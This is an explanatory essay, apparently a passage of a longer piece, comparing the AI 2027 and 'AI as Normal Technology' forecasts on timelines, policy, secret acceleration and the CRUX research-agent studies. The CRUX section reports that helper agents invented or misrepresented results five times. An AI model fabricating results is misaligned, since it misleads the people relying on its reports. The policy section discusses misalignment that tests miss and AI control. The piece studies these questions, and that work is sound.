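The signatories expected that in early 2029 the world would probably look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about science was bolder, and it failed after about a year.

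Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in his newsletter how a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The conjecture had been open since 2008. The system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The company then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice. AI also settled other well-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026.

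Most readers in 2025 would have said that an AI that proved an important conjecture in three days had independently done new science. It is therefore unconvincing to defend the prediction by arguing that the AI didn't work "independently", since people built it and chose the conjecture, or that mathematics isn't science. But a computer can check a proof, and it can't check most other research in the same way. When CRUX gave agents open-ended questions about AI in its second study, they did the engineering but produced papers that the human experts rejected. AI can therefore make major discoveries in some fields while failing at ordinary research in others, which the signatories' single prediction about "new science" did not allow for.

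Both sides got this wrong, so the mistake doesn't settle which forecast is right. It does suggest that both misjudged how fast AI's abilities were improving. That is a bigger problem for people who expect slow progress in AI itself, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the economy doesn't depend on that expectation.

The signatories also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon, but the AI 2027 signatories agreed "only barely". At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Each forecast was two to four years later than it had been when AI 2027 came out.

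A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. That milestone is close to strong AGI, so at least some of them now think strong AGI will probably come before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor's views have not shifted in the same way. The agreement depended on when the two sides wrote their statement. Kokotajlo could not have signed it in April 2025, when his median forecast was 2028, and the group's dates moved earlier again within months of its publication.

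### Policy

The signatories agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They therefore recommended treating every system as possibly misaligned. They supported alignment research but did not want anyone to rely on alignment as the last line of defence. They disagreed about whether control can work without alignment, but this matters mainly for superhuman AI, so they could recommend nearly the same precautions for the AI of 2025.

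They also wanted independent auditors to test leading models during and after training, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They agreed that governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what AI companies are doing. None of this was new to either side. AI 2027 conceded more by agreeing that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because people benefit from the products and learn about the risks by using them.

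All five opposed letting current AI systems control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. Few people would dispute this for nuclear weapons, but technology companies are more contentious, since OpenAI and Anthropic both intend AI to do most of their research soon. The AI 2027 side added that it might make sense to hand over important decisions later, once someone has rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or under adequate control.

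Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written in AI as Normal Technology that shared policies mattered more than shared beliefs. They expected even the "easy" measures to be very hard to carry out, and saw little hope for radical measures if governments could not manage the easy ones.

### The warning against secret acceleration

The last of the eleven points is that a secret intelligence explosion, "or anything remotely similar", would be bad. This is conditional, so people could sign it without believing an explosion is likely. Both sides wanted companies to tell the public quickly about safety incidents, test results, trends in AI's abilities, and the methods they use to keep AI under control.

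METR's study of Anthropic was an early test of this, and the result was mixed. Anthropic let METR measure the acceleration and publish its estimate. But Anthropic redacted details of possible bottlenecks, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether bottlenecks will stop an explosion. The public therefore learned little that would help anyone judge whether Anthropic would keep accelerating.

Companies have been more open about where they think research is heading. In July 2026, about 1,300 employees asked the US government to prepare for pacing AI research, warning that leading companies "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to MINT. But governments still can't tell from a company's plans how far its research has got.

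Toner and colleagues had warned in January that a company could speed up its research enormously with few visible effects until it began using the resulting AI outside the company. They wrote that the public depended almost entirely on what companies chose to reveal. METR's study gave the public more information, but it happened only because Anthropic agreed to it.

### The search for shared indicators

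The signatories ended by saying that they were working together on metrics that would show early on which future was arriving. CSET's workshop report, which Larsen helped to write, comes closest to a shared list. It recommends tracking three kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities | Finishing tasks that take people months, coping with vague instructions, learning while working | Few good measures exist apart from METR's time horizons |
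| Tests of AI research skills | Engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, leading a research programme | The authors knew of no benchmarks for the last two |
| Signs inside AI companies | Spending on staff and computers, hiring of junior engineers, how long the best models stay internal | Companies may not want to publish them |

Toner and her co-authors doubted that such evidence would settle the argument in advance, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. In 2025, for example, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict rapid improvement once developers fixed it. Toner and her co-authors also warned that tests of the highest research skills might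 show little progress until shortly before full automation.

Their doubts soon looked justified. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 roughly matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. CRUX's second study, published around the same time, found poor research taste in agents working on open-ended questions. CRUX tested models other than Opus 5, which may explain part of the difference, but each side can still treat the result it prefers as the one that matters.

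The Golden Gate Institute for AI has worked to bring the two sides together. Steve Newman, who works there, helped produce the CSET report and took part in both CRUX studies. The institute runs The Curve, which brings together several hundred people from AI companies, think tanks, safety organisations and universities. *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, published in Second Thoughts, argued that the institute could contribute a great deal just by getting the right people talking. Narayanan and Kapoor have thanked the institute for its work on identifying the key disagreements and indicators that might settle them.

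Its newsletter, Second Thoughts, has also shown why an overall score can mislead. The AI Futures Project had estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of AI 2027's pace. Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimate, the speed-up that AI gave to research had reached only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted for that date. This speed-up matters far more to the argument because the takeoff depends on it. In January 2026, Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, invited the public to forecast it for the coming year, along with benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion.

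### The CRUX project

CRUX stands for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. Its organisers think benchmarks have a built-in weakness, because a task precise enough for a computer to grade is also precise enough for developers to train a model on. Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is, for example when a website's test for robots blocks an agent that could otherwise have done the job.

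CRUX therefore gives an agent one long task in the real world. People may help with incidental obstacles but must record when they do, and researchers then read the agent's logs to see how it went about the task. This can reveal what AI can do under good conditions before the ability becomes common. But one or two attempts can't show how often an agent would succeed, or whether one model is better than another.

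For the second study, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators to record predictions before seeing any results. One skipped a question, so some figures cover only eleven people.

| Prediction about the agents | Collaborators' forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write a paper worth at least a weak acceptance | 30% chance (median) | No |
| Find something minor that interests the original researchers | 60% chance (median) | Yes |
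| Take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| Get stuck in engineering errors they can't fix | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| Manipulate or cherry-pick results | 7 of 11 expected it | No evidence of it |
| Take a catastrophic action | 2 of 11 expected it | No |

The collaborators overestimated how much trouble the agents would have with engineering and how dishonest they would be. Some helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case. Two papers are too few to show whether 30 percent was a good forecast, but writing it down prevented anyone from claiming afterwards to have known the answer.

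These predictions do not test AI 2027 against AI as Normal Technology, however, because none of the seventeen researchers who wrote the paper that launched CRUX had worked on AI 2027. They came from universities, government, companies and non-profits. Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra joined conversations that informed the project, and Carlini commented on the design of the app experiment. Kapoor and Narayanan lead CRUX with three colleagues. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and warns that this could affect how they design tests and interpret the results.

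Other collaborators hold different views, and the team published the disagreements. According to MINT, the team also wants "adversarial collaborators" to join its core group for future studies. Narayanan wrote that he doubted recursive self-improvement could come simply from raising scores on a larger scale, but that he was "very open" to AI's limits in judgement and creativity changing quickly. If Kokotajlo or Lifland joined a future study, the two sides could write down different predictions before it began.
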